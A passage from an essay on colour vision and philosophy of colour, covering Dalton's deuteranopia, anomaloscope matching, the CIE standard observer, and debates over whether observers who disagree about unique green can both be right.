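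The remains of Dalton's eyes stayed in Manchester, and Hunt and colleagues extracted DNA from them for *The Chemistry of John Dalton's Color Blindness* (1995). BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, describes the method. Hunt used fine forceps to take slivers of dried tissue about a millimetre long and treated them with a reagent that frees DNA from cells. The team then used the polymerase chain reaction, which makes many copies of a stretch of DNA selected by short pieces of DNA called primers. Primers for the gene for the red pigment produced a fragment of the right size, but primers for the green one did not. The team sequenced the gene they had found and compared it with the same gene from other people. They concluded that Dalton had lacked the green pigment, a condition called deuteranopia.

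The red gene was copied from the same slivers, so the failure to copy the green gene is less likely to be due to decay of the old DNA. More direct evidence of what deuteranopia does to the retina comes from *Microspectrophotometric and Psychophysical Results for the Same Deuteranopic Observer* (1984), in which Mollon, Bowmaker and colleagues measured seventeen light-sensitive cells from a deuteranope's surgically removed eye. Five were rods, which serve vision in dim light, two were short-wave cones, ten were long-wave cones and none were middle-wave cones. The sample is small, but if a third of the long- and middle-wave cones had been middle-wave, ten of them picked at random would all have been long-wave less than 2 per cent of the time.

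According to BioWorld, the result contradicted commentators who had agreed, based on Dalton's own description, that he lacked the red pigment. Their mistake is understandable, since he had written that the red end of the spectrum looked like "little more than a shade". Hunt and Mollon concluded that one should be very cautious in interpreting what people with defective colour vision say about it. Dalton had discovered that his colour vision was abnormal by asking sensible questions about what he saw, but he could not have learned from such questions which pigment he lacked.

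### Tests that need no colour names

Modern tests avoid colour names. The best known are the Ishihara plates, which hide a figure among coloured dots. The dots vary in size and brightness, so that only their colour marks out the figure. On one plate, people with normal vision read 74, many colour-blind people read 21, and people who see no colour at all may see no number. A viewer who calls red "blue" would still pass if he could see the 74.

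A second test uses an instrument called an anomaloscope. The viewer sees a disc with pure yellow light in one half and a mixture of red and green light in the other. He adjusts the mixture and the brightness of the yellow until the halves look identical. Short-wave cones barely respond to any of these lights, so a match depends on the other two kinds of cone. Let *r*, *g* and *y* be the amounts of red, green and yellow light, and let *L* and *M* stand for how strongly one unit of each light excites the long-wave and middle-wave cones. The halves match when both kinds of cone respond equally to each half:

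*r·L(red) + g·L(green) = y·L(yellow)*

*r·M(red) + g·M(green) = y·M(yellow)*

For a normal observer, the two equations together fix the proportion of red to green, and in practice he accepts only a narrow range around it. A deuteranope like Dalton has no middle-wave cones, so the second equation does not apply to him. For any values of *r* and *g*, some value of *y* satisfies the first. He therefore shows a loss of discrimination, accepting any mixture from pure red to pure green as a match for the yellow, provided that he can adjust the yellow's brightness.

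Other people have all three kinds of cone, but one of their pigments responds best at an unusual wavelength. They still have two equations, with different numbers in one of them, so they too settle on a definite mixture, but with more green or more red than usual. This shifted response is often less clear-cut in practice, because many people with such a pigment also accept a wider range of mixtures than normal, and healthy observers differ slightly from one another.

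The equations also show why the two abnormalities differ as evidence. A normal observer's match satisfies both equations, including the deuteranope's single one, so the deuteranope accepts it. Normal observers reject most of his matches. On this instrument, then, they can distinguish all the lights that he can, and many that he can't. When the abnormal observer has a shifted response instead, he and normal observers reject each other's matches. Each can distinguish lights that look identical to the other, so the matches give no reason to favour either.

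### Proving a loss with marked samples

Isaac Dickinson could therefore have checked the answer to his question himself. Suppose he buys two rolls of cloth that look alike to him, one that his neighbours call red and one that they call green. He cuts ten squares from each, marks the backs with the roll they came from, and puts the squares under glass so nobody can feel the weave. He shuffles them and asks a stranger to sort them into two piles by sight, then asks a second stranger who has never met the first. If both separate the rolls perfectly, he can rule out luck, because someone guessing would sort them perfectly only about once in half a million attempts. He then sorts the squares himself with the backs hidden, and each of his piles contains cloth from both rolls.

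He only has to read his own marks on the back of the cloth, so he does not have to take anyone's word for how it looks or accept anyone's use of "red". The method would not work for a shifted response, because no mark could record where the boundary between red and orange ought to fall.

Broackes, in *Colour blindness*, reports that people with only two kinds of cone keep some ability to tell red from green, contrary to the usual view that they see only yellows and blues. If a subject happened to get a few squares right in the test, that would therefore prove little. Such people can even do better than normal observers at some tasks. The title of a 1992 paper in Mollon's *Publications* states that they "detect colour-camouflaged objects that are not detected by trichromats" (people with all three kinds of cone). Presumably the varied colours that hide the object from other people do not distract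 them.

Marked samples also show only that one person sees less than another. *A two-step method for identifying photopigment opsin and rhodopsin gene sequences* included three people who might have four kinds of colour-sensitive pigment. If such a person could reliably sort cloths that look identical to everyone else, normal observers would be the ones who see less.

Dalton had an even simpler way to check his friends' colour judgements. He kept samples of coloured thread, and Cliff, in *John Dalton and colour blindness*, describes a surviving booklet in which he noted that one knot of silk, which looks green to her, looked brown to him by day and blue by candlelight. In his letter of February 1794 he wrote that pink and light blue ribbons, which looked almost the same to him by day, were "as opposite as black and white" by candlelight. He could have asked his friends to sort those ribbons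 at noon, kept the two piles apart until evening, and seen by candlelight that his friends were right.

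## The standard observer that colour science fixed by agreement

Dalton had to ask his friends what people with ordinary eyes saw, but a paint manufacturer today can use a table to work out whether two colours match for a normal observer. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE, from its French name) adopted the table in 1931. It sets out the colour matches of a "standard observer", whom Brainard and Stockman's *Colorimetry* defines as a hypothetical individual. This observer is normal because a committee agreed on the numbers, whereas Crispin Wright's normal observer resembles the majority and Pettit's is someone whose responses people have found no reason to discount.

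This observer never judges that anything is red, only that two patches of light look the same. The basic equation becomes:

*lights A and B match if and only if they would look the same to the standard observer in standard conditions.*

### The matching experiments

W. D. Wright of Imperial College London (not the philosopher) and J. Guild of the National Physical Laboratory collected the data independently in the 1920s. Broadbent reconstructs their work in *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*.

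W. D. Wright's ten observers, all with normal colour vision, looked at a small square divided in half. One half showed light of a single wavelength. The other showed a mixture of red, green and blue light (650, 530 and 460 nanometres), and each observer adjusted the three amounts until the halves looked the same. Guild had tested seven observers more than a year earlier, using coloured filters in front of white lamps.

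Often no mixture of the three lights matches a pure spectral colour, because the mixture looks too pale. The observer then adds one of the three lights to the half of the square showing the spectral colour, and the experimenter records that amount as negative. The amounts a person needs to match a light of fixed power at each wavelength give three curves, called the person's colour-matching functions.

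The two sets of results were not directly comparable, since the experimenters had mixed different lights. But colour matches add up, to a good approximation. If light A matches B, and C matches D, then A and C together match B and D together. One can therefore calculate how much of some other red, green and blue an observer would have needed. W. D. Wright and Guild each converted their results to the laboratory's standard lights. When Wright published his results, Guild saw that they were almost identical to his own, and he averaged the two sets.

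The agreement is impressive, but it leaves out one large difference between people. W. D. Wright chose each observer's units so that equal amounts of red and green matched a particular yellow, and equal amounts of green and blue a particular blue-green. Smith and Pokorny (2003), in *Color Matching and Color Discrimination*, explain that these units separate differences in the cones from differences in the yellow pigments that filter light on its way to them. The pigments affect only the match to white, which varied widely between people. The share of red in the mixture ran from 0.15 to 0.35, and the share of green from 0.32 to 0.54. W. D. Wright averaged these values with a rough graphical method whose precision Broadbent doubts.

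The results also gave only the proportions of the three lights, not their absolute power. To fill the gap, the CIE used a curve it had adopted in 1924, which describes how bright each wavelength looks and came from quite different observations. Let *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* be the proportions of the three lights at some wavelength, *l₁*, *l₂* and *l₃* the brightness of one unit of each, and *V* the value of the 1924 curve there. The first matching function at that wavelength is then:

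*c₁ · V / (l₁c₁ + l₂c₂ + l₃c₃)*

The standard observer combines the colour matches of seventeen people with a brightness curve derived from other people. That curve turned out to be far too low at the blue and violet end of the spectrum, and the error passed into the matching functions.

### Three numbers for any light

The CIE next re-expressed the functions in terms of three imaginary lights, X, Y and Z, which removed the negative numbers. This did not alter any match. Brainard and Stockman compare the choice of lights to the choice between feet and metres. For any light, one can now calculate:

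*X = K · Σ P(λ) · x̄(λ)*

Here λ is the wavelength, and Σ is the sum over the visible spectrum, usually in steps of 5 or 10 nanometres. *P(λ)* is the light's power at λ. *x̄(λ)* is the first matching function, the amount of X that the standard observer needs to match one unit of power at λ. The constant *K* sets the scale. Y and Z come from the same formula with the other two functions, *ȳ* and *z̄*. The three results are the light's tristimulus values, and two lights match for the standard observer when they have the same three values. For a painted surface, *P(λ)* is the lamp's power at λ multiplied by the fraction the paint reflects, so two paints can match under one lamp but not under another.

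A toy version has only three wavelength bands and one matching function. The standard observer weights the bands 1, 2 and 1. Light A has power 2, 1 and 2 in the three bands, and light B has 1, 2 and 1. Suppose two other people, Clare and David, have different weights.

| Observer | Weights | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 2, 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| Clare | 1, 1, 2 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
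| David | 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 6 + 0 = 7 |

The standard observer's weights are the average of Clare's and David's. The lights match for the standard observer, but Clare and David both see a difference. Lights can therefore match for an averaged observer without matching for any of the people whose weights were averaged.

Clare's response is shifted, but she has not lost any discrimination. If light C has power 1, 2 and 2, she scores both A and C at 7, while the standard observer scores A at 6 and C at 7. Each accepts a match that the other rejects.

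### Two degrees and ten

The observers of 1931 looked at a patch about two degrees wide, roughly two fingernails side by side at arm's length. The standard conditions are otherwise looser than Crispin Wright's cloudy summer noon. Two lights that match still match after the eye has adapted to a moderately bright coloured light, although both may now look a different colour, so the CIE doesn't need to specify the surroundings closely. The light must be bright enough for the match to depend on the cones and not the rods, but not so intense that it bleaches the cones' pigments, because lights that matched before may then look different. *Colorimetry* (CIE, 2006) gives the 1931 observer's range as patches from about one to four degrees, seen at daylight levels.

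Colours that match in a small patch may not match in a larger one, because a yellow pigment covers the centre of the retina and thins out towards the edges. In 1964 the CIE added a second standard observer for patches wider than four degrees. Its functions come mainly from 49 people whom Stiles and Burch had tested with a ten-degree field. Observers may see an ill-defined spot wherever they look in a field that large, and these observers had to ignore it. Stiles and Burch also kept the lights bright to limit the influence of the rods, and corrected mathematically for what remained.

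Two lights can therefore match for one standard observer and not for the other, and neither result is wrong. Whether they match depends on the conditions, as in Johnston's relativised formula. By convention, display makers use the 1931 observer, while industries that colour surfaces use the 1964 one.

### How far real people are from the standard

People with healthy colour vision differ a good deal in how their eyes filter and absorb light. According to Brainard and Stockman, the density of the yellow pigment at the centre of the retina, measured at 460 nanometres, ranges from 0 to about 1.2. At 0 all the light of that wavelength gets through, and at 1.2 only about 6 per cent does. The lens also yellows with age, and a common genetic variant shifts the peak sensitivity of the long-wave cone pigment by several nanometres.

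Few researchers measure a person's matching functions directly, because it takes so long. Ragoo, Farup and Wold (2024) built a colorimeter from 3D-printed parts and LEDs to do this, which they describe in *Apparatus and method for measuring individual color-matching functions*. Three people aged 35, 51 and 62 matched 33 nearly pure lights, from 400 to 720 nanometres, at least three times each, which took each person 15 to 20 hours. Their results differed most below 480 nanometres, in the function for blue, and did not differ significantly above 620 nanometres.

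Ragoo and colleagues compared their observers' average with the one Stiles and Burch published in 1955, not with the CIE's 1931 functions. The new function for blue lay clearly closer to the red end of the spectrum than the earlier one. Age may explain part of this, since the three observers were on average 19 years older than the earlier group. But the measurements also failed a check. The functions should have implied that each observer would match one unit of the instrument's blue light with one unit of the same light, but they implied 0.63, 0.77 and 0.60 units. When the experimenters told the observers to start by adding plenty of red and green to the test light, the blue settings at 450 nanometres rose from 0.65, 0.80 and 0.63 to 0.93, 1.33 and 1.27. The observers had apparently been matching brightness at the expense of colour purity. Because the study had only three observers and its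 results were so sensitive to the instructions, it is more useful as a guide to measuring departures than as evidence of their usual size.

Studies with larger samples need a quicker method. Luo, Song and Stockman, in *Color-Matching Function Affecting Color Reproduction in Displays*, report a project in which a hundred Chinese observers each matched a white light eleven times, using different sets of LEDs. The researchers used the matches to estimate seven features of each person's eyes, then calculated the matching functions from those. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *The Age Effect on Observer Colour Matching and Individual Colour Matching Functions*, found that some of the averages the CIE assumes, including the density of the central yellow pigment, do not fit these observers, so an average taken from one population may not suit another.

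Luo and colleagues also tested whether such individual functions predict new matches. Ten people adjusted the white of one display until it matched another's, for eleven pairs of displays. Their matches varied by 2.82 units between people and by 1.14 between one person's attempts, on a scale where one unit is roughly the smallest difference a careful observer notices. In a second experiment, five people matched coloured surfaces, with figures of 2.12 and 0.62. People's own functions predicted their matches best and the 1931 functions worst. Both experiments used ten-degree fields, which put the 1931 functions at a disadvantage, but individual functions also predicted matches better than the CIE's ten-degree ones.

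The most direct figures for distance from the standard come from a simulation by Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026) in *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics*. They took 151 observers with normal colour vision from the model in Asano, Fairchild and Blondé (2016), *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model*, and calculated what each would see when a display showed a colour exactly right for the 1964 standard observer. On average the modelled observers saw a colour 1.2 to 2.5 units away, depending on the colour shown. When a laser instrument produced the same colours from a few very narrow bands of wavelengths, the distance was 1.9 to 4.9 units with one choice of bands and 0.6 to 1.9 with another.

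How far a person differs from the standard observer therefore depends on which lights they compare. Two physically identical lights match for everyone, including Clare. She disagrees with the standard observer only about lights whose spectra differ in certain wavelength bands. This mattered less when most lights and dyes had broad spectra, but *Validation Experiment for Individual Observer Color Matching Functions* (2025) points out that modern displays and lamps increasingly use narrow bands. Korchagin and colleagues mention an experiment in which people matched whites by eye on an ordinary display and a laser projector, and the matched whites differed by up to 18.5 units.

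### What stipulation buys and costs

A fixed observer lets a dye works in one country and a customer in another compare measurements made years apart. It also lets Clare learn that she is unusual without finding any neighbours. She can measure her own colour-matching functions without using colour names and compare them with the table, which is the same for everyone.

Pettit has remarked that a referee's authority does not depend on detection. A goal counts if a football referee awards it, even if a replay shows that the ball never crossed the line. The CIE has this kind of authority over which lights match for the 1931 observer. The answer is calculated from the lights' spectra, and no survey of real people could overturn it.

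But the CIE also describes its functions as "representative of the colour-matching properties of observers with normal colour vision", a factual claim that is not quite true of the 1931 observer. Brainard and Stockman report considerable evidence that the functions differ from those of the average person, mainly because of the 1924 brightness curve. In slides from July 2025, Stockman calls the choice of that curve a mistake that still causes trouble a century later. A standard set purely by agreement could be inconvenient but not mistaken, so colour scientists evidently expect theirs to describe people as well.

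Colour scientists have long known about the error. Deane Judd proposed a correction in 1951, and the CIE has since recommended new functions based on the sensitivities of the cones. But the old observer remains in use because too many instruments and too much data depend on it. Conventions ordinarily have this drawback, and for most purposes it seems worth accepting.

The standard also doesn't specify how large a departure must be to count as abnormal. Korchagin and colleagues remark that no real observer is the standard observer, so merely departing from it cannot be a defect. One remedy is to publish the spread along with the average. Nimeroff, Rosenblatt and Dannemiller (1961), in *Variability of Spectral Tristimulus Values*, worked out a standard observer of this kind, with separate figures for how much people differ from one another and how much one person varies between attempts. With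 those figures, Clare could tell whether her departure was larger than most people's, but not whether anything was wrong with her eyes.

Someone can accept all the standard observer's matches without having normal vision. A deuteranope like Dalton would accept them if his eyes were otherwise typical. W. D. Wright could not use the standard to exclude people like Dalton, because it did not yet exist. He chose observers whose colour vision already counted as normal, so the CIE's agreement settled the details of normal vision but relied on an earlier judgment about who had it.

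## Unique green and healthy observers who disagree

The CIE's table can show that two lights match, but not what colour either of them looks. People with healthy eyes also disagree about what colour a light looks, most widely about unique green. Matthen, in *Unique Hues and Colour Experience*, defines a unique hue as one that people experience as not being a mixture of other hues. Most people have four: a red, a green, a yellow and a blue. Unique green looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Orange is not a unique hue, because it looks both reddish and yellowish. The definition concerns only how a colour looks, so a painter might mix blue and yellow paint to get a unique green, provided the result looks neither bluish nor yellowish.

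Webster, Miyahara and colleagues (2000), in *Variations in normal color vision. II. Unique hues*, describe one way of measuring a person's unique hues. The observer first looks at a grey screen for three minutes. A small coloured square then appears for about a quarter of a second, and in the test for green the observer must say whether it is too blue or too yellow, with no option to answer "just right". A computer adjusts the next square based on the answer, randomly alternating between two such sequences. The observer's unique green is the hue at which she gives the two answers equally often. Many other experiments use light of a single wavelength, so the result is a wavelength in nanometres, on a visible spectrum that runs from about 400 to 700.

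### How far healthy observers disagree

*Locating the Unique Hues* (Allen 2010) discusses the best-known figures, which Schefrin and Werner published in 1990. Their observers had all passed standard tests for colour blindness such as the Ishihara plates. They placed unique green at 509 nanometres on average, but individual settings ranged from 488 to 536. Their settings for unique blue ranged from 465 to 495. The two ranges overlap, so one person's unique green can be another's unique blue even though both pass the tests.

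An earlier experiment by Hurvich and colleagues, whose results Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, reproduces, shows how fifty normal observers were spread out:

| Unique green (nanometres) | 490 | 500 | 503 | 507 | 513 | 517 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of observers | 5 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

Even the most popular setting suited only 15 of the 50 people. The philosopher Ned Block concluded that if any one of them picked a chip as unique green, most of the others would see it as slightly bluish or yellowish.

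In 2004 Rolf Kuehni pooled the results of many such experiments. In those that used single wavelengths, unique green ranged from about 490 to 555 nanometres, overlapping with unique blue at one end and unique yellow at the other. Allen warns against this kind of pooling, because a light's apparent hue also depends on its brightness, which differed between laboratories. The overlap with yellow appears only in the pooled figures.

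Measuring the disagreement in nanometres also exaggerates it. People are poor at telling wavelengths apart between about 510 and 555 nanometres, where a large change in wavelength makes only a small change in colour. Allen illustrates this with Munsell chips, painted samples that differ by roughly equal visible steps. One step covers about 9 nanometres in the green part of the spectrum and under 3 in the yellow part. He also cites a study by Wuerger and colleagues, who allowed for this unevenness and found that people varied from one another only 1.5 times as much as each person varied between attempts.

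Part of the spread in unique green comes from variation in each person's own settings. Webster and colleagues tested 31 observers on two days. The two days' settings correlated at 0.8 or better for red, yellow and blue, but at no more than 0.54 for green, so a person would need to measure her unique green many times to learn whether it was unusual. Inconsistency does not explain all of the spread, because unique green ranged over the equivalent of 491 to 562 nanometres across all 51 of their observers and still ranged from 504 to 560 among the 26 most consistent.

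The overlap between green and blue is less well established than the disagreement about unique green, which appears with pure lights, computer screens and painted chips. Schefrin and Werner tested people aged 13 to 74, and Allen notes that no single experiment on younger people has reproduced the overlap. Kuehni did not find it with painted chips either.

The disagreement could be about words, as Dalton once thought his own was. In *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, Logvinenko and Geithner asked 173 untrained people to pick out every Munsell paper with a unique hue. Only 55 picked exactly four. The others picked anywhere from none to nine, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguity of the instruction to judge by introspection whether a hue is pure. Some of the spread in unique green may come from the same ambiguity, since one person may apply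 "not at all bluish" more strictly than another, but probably not all of it does. Healthy people also differ in their matches on the anomaloscope, where nobody has to name a colour, so at least some lights do look different to them. This doesn't show that those differences produce the spread in unique green.

### What might cause the differences

The most obvious explanations for the disagreement are differences in the eye. Schefrin and Werner found that unique green moves towards shorter wavelengths with age, and attributed this to clouding of the lens. Allen suggests that the shortest-wavelength settings might therefore be errors, like those elderly people make about small print. Block had already objected that treating them as errors would be ageist. A bigger problem for the ageing explanation is that the visual system compensates for changes in the eye. Webster (2020), in *The Verriest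 Lecture*, describes patients who saw a very blue world just after surgeons replaced a clouded lens. Over weeks or months, the light that looked white to them drifted back towards the one that had looked white before the operation. He also reports that unique hues change less over a lifetime than one would expect from changes in the eye alone.

In 2000, Webster and colleagues had tested more generally whether differences in the eye could explain why people disagree about unique hues. A yellow lens or an unusual cone pigment would shift a person's unique blue and yellow as well as her unique green. Using the colour matches of the 49 people whose data underlie the CIE's ten-degree observer, they calculated how the hues should vary together if everyone's brain combined the cone signals in the same fixed way. Unique blue and unique yellow should have had a correlation of 0.99. Among their own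 observers it was −0.24, which was not distinguishable from chance, and neither was the correlation for any other pair of hues. No single feature of the eye seems able to shift the four hues independently.

Jordan and Mollon offered a more hopeful explanation. Each person's visual system may learn to correct for the pigment in her own eye when she looks at ordinary objects, which reflect a broad mixture of wavelengths. The correction would then go wrong for the pure lights used in a laboratory, so people who agreed about leaves would disagree about spectral green. Webster and colleagues calculated that this would produce about 7 degrees of disagreement on the hue circle for the colors on their screen, but their observers differed by 20 to 40 degrees or more. Kuehni's results with painted chips also count against this explanation, because people disagreed about green chips roughly as much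 as about green lights.

Surroundings may affect which light a person sees as unique yellow. *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming of small spots* cites experiments in which researchers shifted people's unique yellow by changing the spectral character of their environment. But people who live in the same place still differ, and in 2020 Webster called the pattern of differences "enigmatic".

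Disagreement among healthy observers about unique green makes it hard to decide which of them are right. Researchers have looked hard for the sort of explanatory factor that Pettit's account relies on, but have found none that would discredit either side.

### John, Jane and the blue chip

Suppose we put unique green into the basic equation and count as normal everyone who passes the standard tests. No chip looks unique green to all of these people. Byrne and Hilbert (2017) point out in *Color Relationalism and Relativism* that some things would then be bluish green and some yellowish green, but nothing would be unique green, a result they call bizarre. Counting only the people at the average as normal would avoid this result, but Allen finds that ad hoc and estimates that about 90 per cent of Schefrin and Werner's observers would then be misperceiving unique green.

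The philosopher Michael Tye gave the problem its usual form in 2006, using blue. John and Jane both pass the standard tests, and both look at the same chip in good light. It looks pure blue, or "true blue", to John and slightly greenish blue to Jane. Tye argues that they can't both be right, because nothing can be pure blue and greenish blue all over at once. He also rejects the idea that both are wrong, because it is implausible that no normal person in good light would see the chip as it is. He concludes that one of them misperceives it.

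In *True Colors*, Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin set out and criticise two explanations that Tye considered for how that could happen. On the first, John's or Jane's visual system is not working as evolution designed it to. Tye doubted this, since human colour vision evolved under many kinds of light and against many backgrounds, and no single setting counts as the intended one. On the second, people evolved to detect broad colours such as blue but not fine shades such as pure blue, because detecting the fine shades brought no advantage. John and Jane are then both right that the chip is blue, and one of them is right about the shade by luck. "God knows which hue chip 527 is," Tye wrote, but people may never find out.

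Cohen and colleagues reply that people disagree about broad colours as well. In an experiment by Malkoc and others, people sorted 34 samples into eight colour categories. For each of seven samples, at least one person called it blue and at least one other put it in a different category. Only two of the seven reached 80 per cent agreement. Tye answered that such disagreements need not involve error. If a surface looks orange to John and red to Jane, then John sees it as reddish and yellowish, while Jane sees it as reddish and misses the yellow. In *The Truth about "The Truth about True Blue"* (2007), Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin point out that someone who misses the yellow in a surface is not a reliable detector of yellow, or of orange. This seems to refute Tye's second explanation as he first stated it, since it held that all normal observers detect the broad colours reliably.

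It does not refute his main claim, that one of the two is wrong. Byrne and Hilbert defended that claim without appealing to evolution. In *Truest blue* (2007) they describe the same situation, suppose that the chip is true blue, and conclude that Jane is misperceiving it. They see no paradox in this. They say John's experience is correct because he sees the chip as true blue and it is true blue. Cohen and colleagues object that this only restates what being correct means, and doesn't explain what could make John, rather than Jane, the one who meets that condition.

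The strength of that objection depends on what colours are. If the chip's colour is a way of reflecting light, as Byrne and Hilbert believe, then a fact about the chip and a fact about what John's experience represents together make him right, just as a picture can hang straight although one of two people sees it as crooked. Byrne and Hilbert treat colour much as Locke treated shape, and on their view a definition of colour need not mention normal observers. But nobody has explained how to find out what John's experience represents in this much detail. Cutter, in *Unknowable Color Facts*, thinks this would take a complete theory of how mental states represent the world, and that such a theory would need a breakthrough that is hard even to imagine at present.

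So Byrne and Hilbert accept that there may be facts about colour that nobody can know, but they deny that this puts every colour beyond knowledge. People know that lemons are yellow and that red cabbages are purple. At worst, they can't know that a given lemon is unique yellow. Cutter adds that small, systematic errors are common in other parts of vision. For example, people misjudge angles in predictable ways. He also defends the view against the charge that it is arbitrary. It would be arbitrary to say that John is right or that Jane is, but Tye says only that one of them is.

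Allen is more optimistic. He argues that normal people see colours correctly "roughly speaking", though he does not give unique green a precise location. If a chip looks unique green to one person and bluish green to another, they agree that it is greenish. Even a pure light that one person sees as unique blue and another as unique green is a cool colour to both, and about 40 of 110 languages in one survey appear to use a single word for green and blue. He is right that this agreement makes it hard to maintain that normal people are hopelessly unreliable about colour. But it doesn't settle the exact shade, because two people who agree that a chip is greenish may never agree on whether it is also bluish.

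Someone who thinks colours are objective can also deny that any surface has a pure hue. *Tye's Missing Shade of Blue* (2007) argues that this is the most reasonable conclusion, accepting the result that Byrne and Hilbert found bizarre. John's judgment that the chip is pure blue would then be false, as would any rival claim that a chip is pure blue.

### Making colour relative to the observer

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote on Socrates) takes the answer that Tye ruled out first. Jonathan Cohen, in *Color Relationalism*, defines his view as the view that colours are "constituted in terms of relations to perceiving subjects and perceptual circumstances". Being a teacher is a plainer example of a relation of this sort, since nobody is a teacher without standing in the right relation to some students. His argument, which Hansen sets out with unique green as the example,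 runs as follows when applied to the blue chip:

1. John and Jane are both normal observers, and they disagree about whether the chip is pure blue.
2. There is no good reason to count one of their judgments as correct and the other as incorrect.
3. It is implausible that both are incorrect.
4. So both are correct, which means that they cannot really contradict each other.
5. The best way to explain this is that the chip is pure blue for John in these conditions, and greenish blue for Jane in these conditions.

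The argument depends mainly on step 2. Tye, Byrne and Hilbert can agree that nobody has a good reason to prefer John to Jane, and still say that one of them is correct. Cohen infers from the lack of such a reason that there is no fact about which of them is correct. He supports this inference with a principle that theories should avoid arbitrary stipulations where they can, and with the difficulty of imagining what would make one observer right. That is a reason to prefer his view if it has no comparable problems.

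Byrne and Hilbert think that Cohen's view has a large problem, which they illustrate by comparing colour with poison. A plant can be poisonous to people and harmless to deer, and "poisonous to Ben" clearly means that eating the plant makes Ben ill. The obvious definition of "pure blue for John" is "disposed to look pure blue to John". But on Cohen's view nothing is pure blue without qualification, so the words "pure blue" in the definition must also be made relative to somebody, and the definition explains nothing. Boghossian and Velleman found a similar circle in the dispositional account. One possible reply is to describe John's response without using a colour word for the chip. Cutter considers a version of this reply, on which a thing is red for someone if it causes a certain type of experience in her. The type of experience then plays the part that illness plays for poison.

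Another objection is that if every colour is relative to the observer, nobody can make a mistake about colour. In *A Relationalist's Guide to Error About Color Perception*, Cohen agrees that a theory that made such mistakes impossible could not be correct, but argues that his allows them. Error seems possible when a judgement concerns other conditions or another observer. Jane might look at a chip by candlelight and misjudge what colour it is for her at noon, or might wrongly assume that it is greenish blue for John. But she can't easily be wrong about the colour it has for her here and now.

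Cutter argues that relationalism has unknowable colour facts too. If a flower is coloured for an ant only when it produces colour experience in the ant, nobody can know whether it is coloured for ants without knowing whether ants have experiences at all. He extends the point to the exact character of another creature's experience. This removes much of relationalism's apparent advantage over Tye's view. But on Tye's view Jane can't find out whether she herself sees the chip correctly, while on Cohen's view the doubtful cases concern what the chip is like for someone else.

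### Is "green" like "hot"?

Mario Gómez-Torrente has tried to show that John and Jane can both be right without making observers part of the nature of colour. Hansen, who disputes the details, explains the idea with two people, Wy and Zed, and water at 35 degrees. Zed calls water hot from 35 degrees upwards, and Wy only from 40. When Zed says that the water is hot and Wy says that it isn't, both speak truly. Their habits settle which range of temperatures each of them means by "hot", but temperature itself doesn't depend on either of them.

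Colour words might work in the same way. Suppose that for Wy a light stops being bluish at 490 nanometres and starts being yellowish at 510, while Zed's limits are 500 and 520. A light of 500 nanometres is in the middle of Wy's range for unique green but at the blue edge of Zed's. Each is right about the range he has in mind. Gómez-Torrente prefers this account to relationalism partly because of sentences such as "If my eyes were just a bit different, this light would stop being unique green". Relationalism implies that the sentence is true when it means unique green for the speaker, but it sounds false to Gómez-Torrente and the people he asked.

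Hansen's objection concerns comparisons. Wy and Zed may disagree about whether the water is hot, but not about whether 40 degrees is hotter than 35. They can, however, disagree about which of two lights is greener. Wy, whose unique green is centred on 500 nanometres, will find a light of 500 greener than one of 510, and Zed will find the reverse. Defining "greener" as "closer to the speaker's own unique green" would not remove every such disagreement. Two people who both place unique green at 500 could still disagree about whether 490 or 510 is closer to it, because one is more sensitive to traces of blue and the other to traces of yellow.

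Gómez-Torrente replied that nobody had shown that such a disagreement exists, that the question might have no definite answer, and that a fixed scaling factor could settle it by making distances on the blue side comparable with those on the yellow side. Hansen concedes the first point but thinks the disagreement likely, since Kuehni expected observers to differ in their sensitivity to different parts of the colour circle. Hansen also finds it fairly easy to say which of two greens on opposite sides of unique green is greener. The scaling factor could only come from averaging many people's sensitivities, and there is no more reason to treat the average as correct here than there is for unique green itself.

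In the end Hansen supplies a repair of his own, on which each speaker has a personal scaling factor. For someone whose unique green is at 500 nanometres, let the distance of a light of wavelength λ from unique green be

*a · (500 − λ)* on the blue side, and *b · (λ − 500)* on the yellow side.

The greener of two lights is the one with the smaller distance. If Zed is twice as sensitive to yellow, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, then 490 is at a distance of 10 and 510 at a distance of 20, so 490 is greener. If Wy has the opposite weights, 510 is greener. Hansen compares this with asking whether a tall, lean basketball player is bigger than a shorter, heavier wrestler. The answer depends on how much importance the speaker gives to height relative to mass, although both are objective.

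The repair appears to work, but it makes the meaning of the word depend more and more on each speaker's psychology. The only remaining difference from relationalism is that people's responses merely determine which physical range "unique green" refers to, much as on Pettit's account of "red". The two views have nearly the same result for an individual judge, because on either view she and her neighbour can both be right.

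### What an unusual judge can learn

Suppose Jane consistently sets unique green at 490 nanometres, day after day, on an apparatus where other people average 509. She has good evidence that she differs from the average by 19 nanometres, and she can predict that a light she sees as pure green will look bluish to most people. But nothing she has learned shows that she is wrong. Her settings are consistent, so there is no conflict among them to investigate. An instrument can measure the light's exact wavelength, but nobody disputes the wavelength.

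If Tye is right, Jane may be wrong and have no way to detect it, but the same is true of her neighbours. Hurvich's fifty observers chose six different settings, and if only one wavelength is unique green, at most 15 of them found it. Tye's account gives no particular reason to think that the people near the average are the likeliest to be right. An average of many measurements is a good guide only when the errors fall more or less evenly around the truth, and there is little reason to expect that if evolution never tuned human eyes to fine shades. Jane should be less confident that her green is the pure one, but she has no reason to move her setting towards 509 nm.

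On Cohen's view she has even less reason to move it. She is right about what is unique green for her, and calling her abnormal means only that few people share her response. The word would still count somewhat against her if she had Dalton's loss of discrimination instead of a shifted response. Relationalism allows that the geranium really was sky-blue for Dalton by day, but he still could not tell apart ribbons that his friends could sort at a glance.

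A defender of the basic equation could also restrict it to colours on which normal observers mostly agree. Jane's judgment that a leaf is green would then be correct in the ordinary way, but the equation would not apply to whether the leaf is unique green. This seems the most natural position for someone who thinks that normal responses determine colours, since there is no normal response to unique green. If Jane runs a paint shop, she still has good reason to remember the 19 nanometres when a customer asks for a green with no blue in it.

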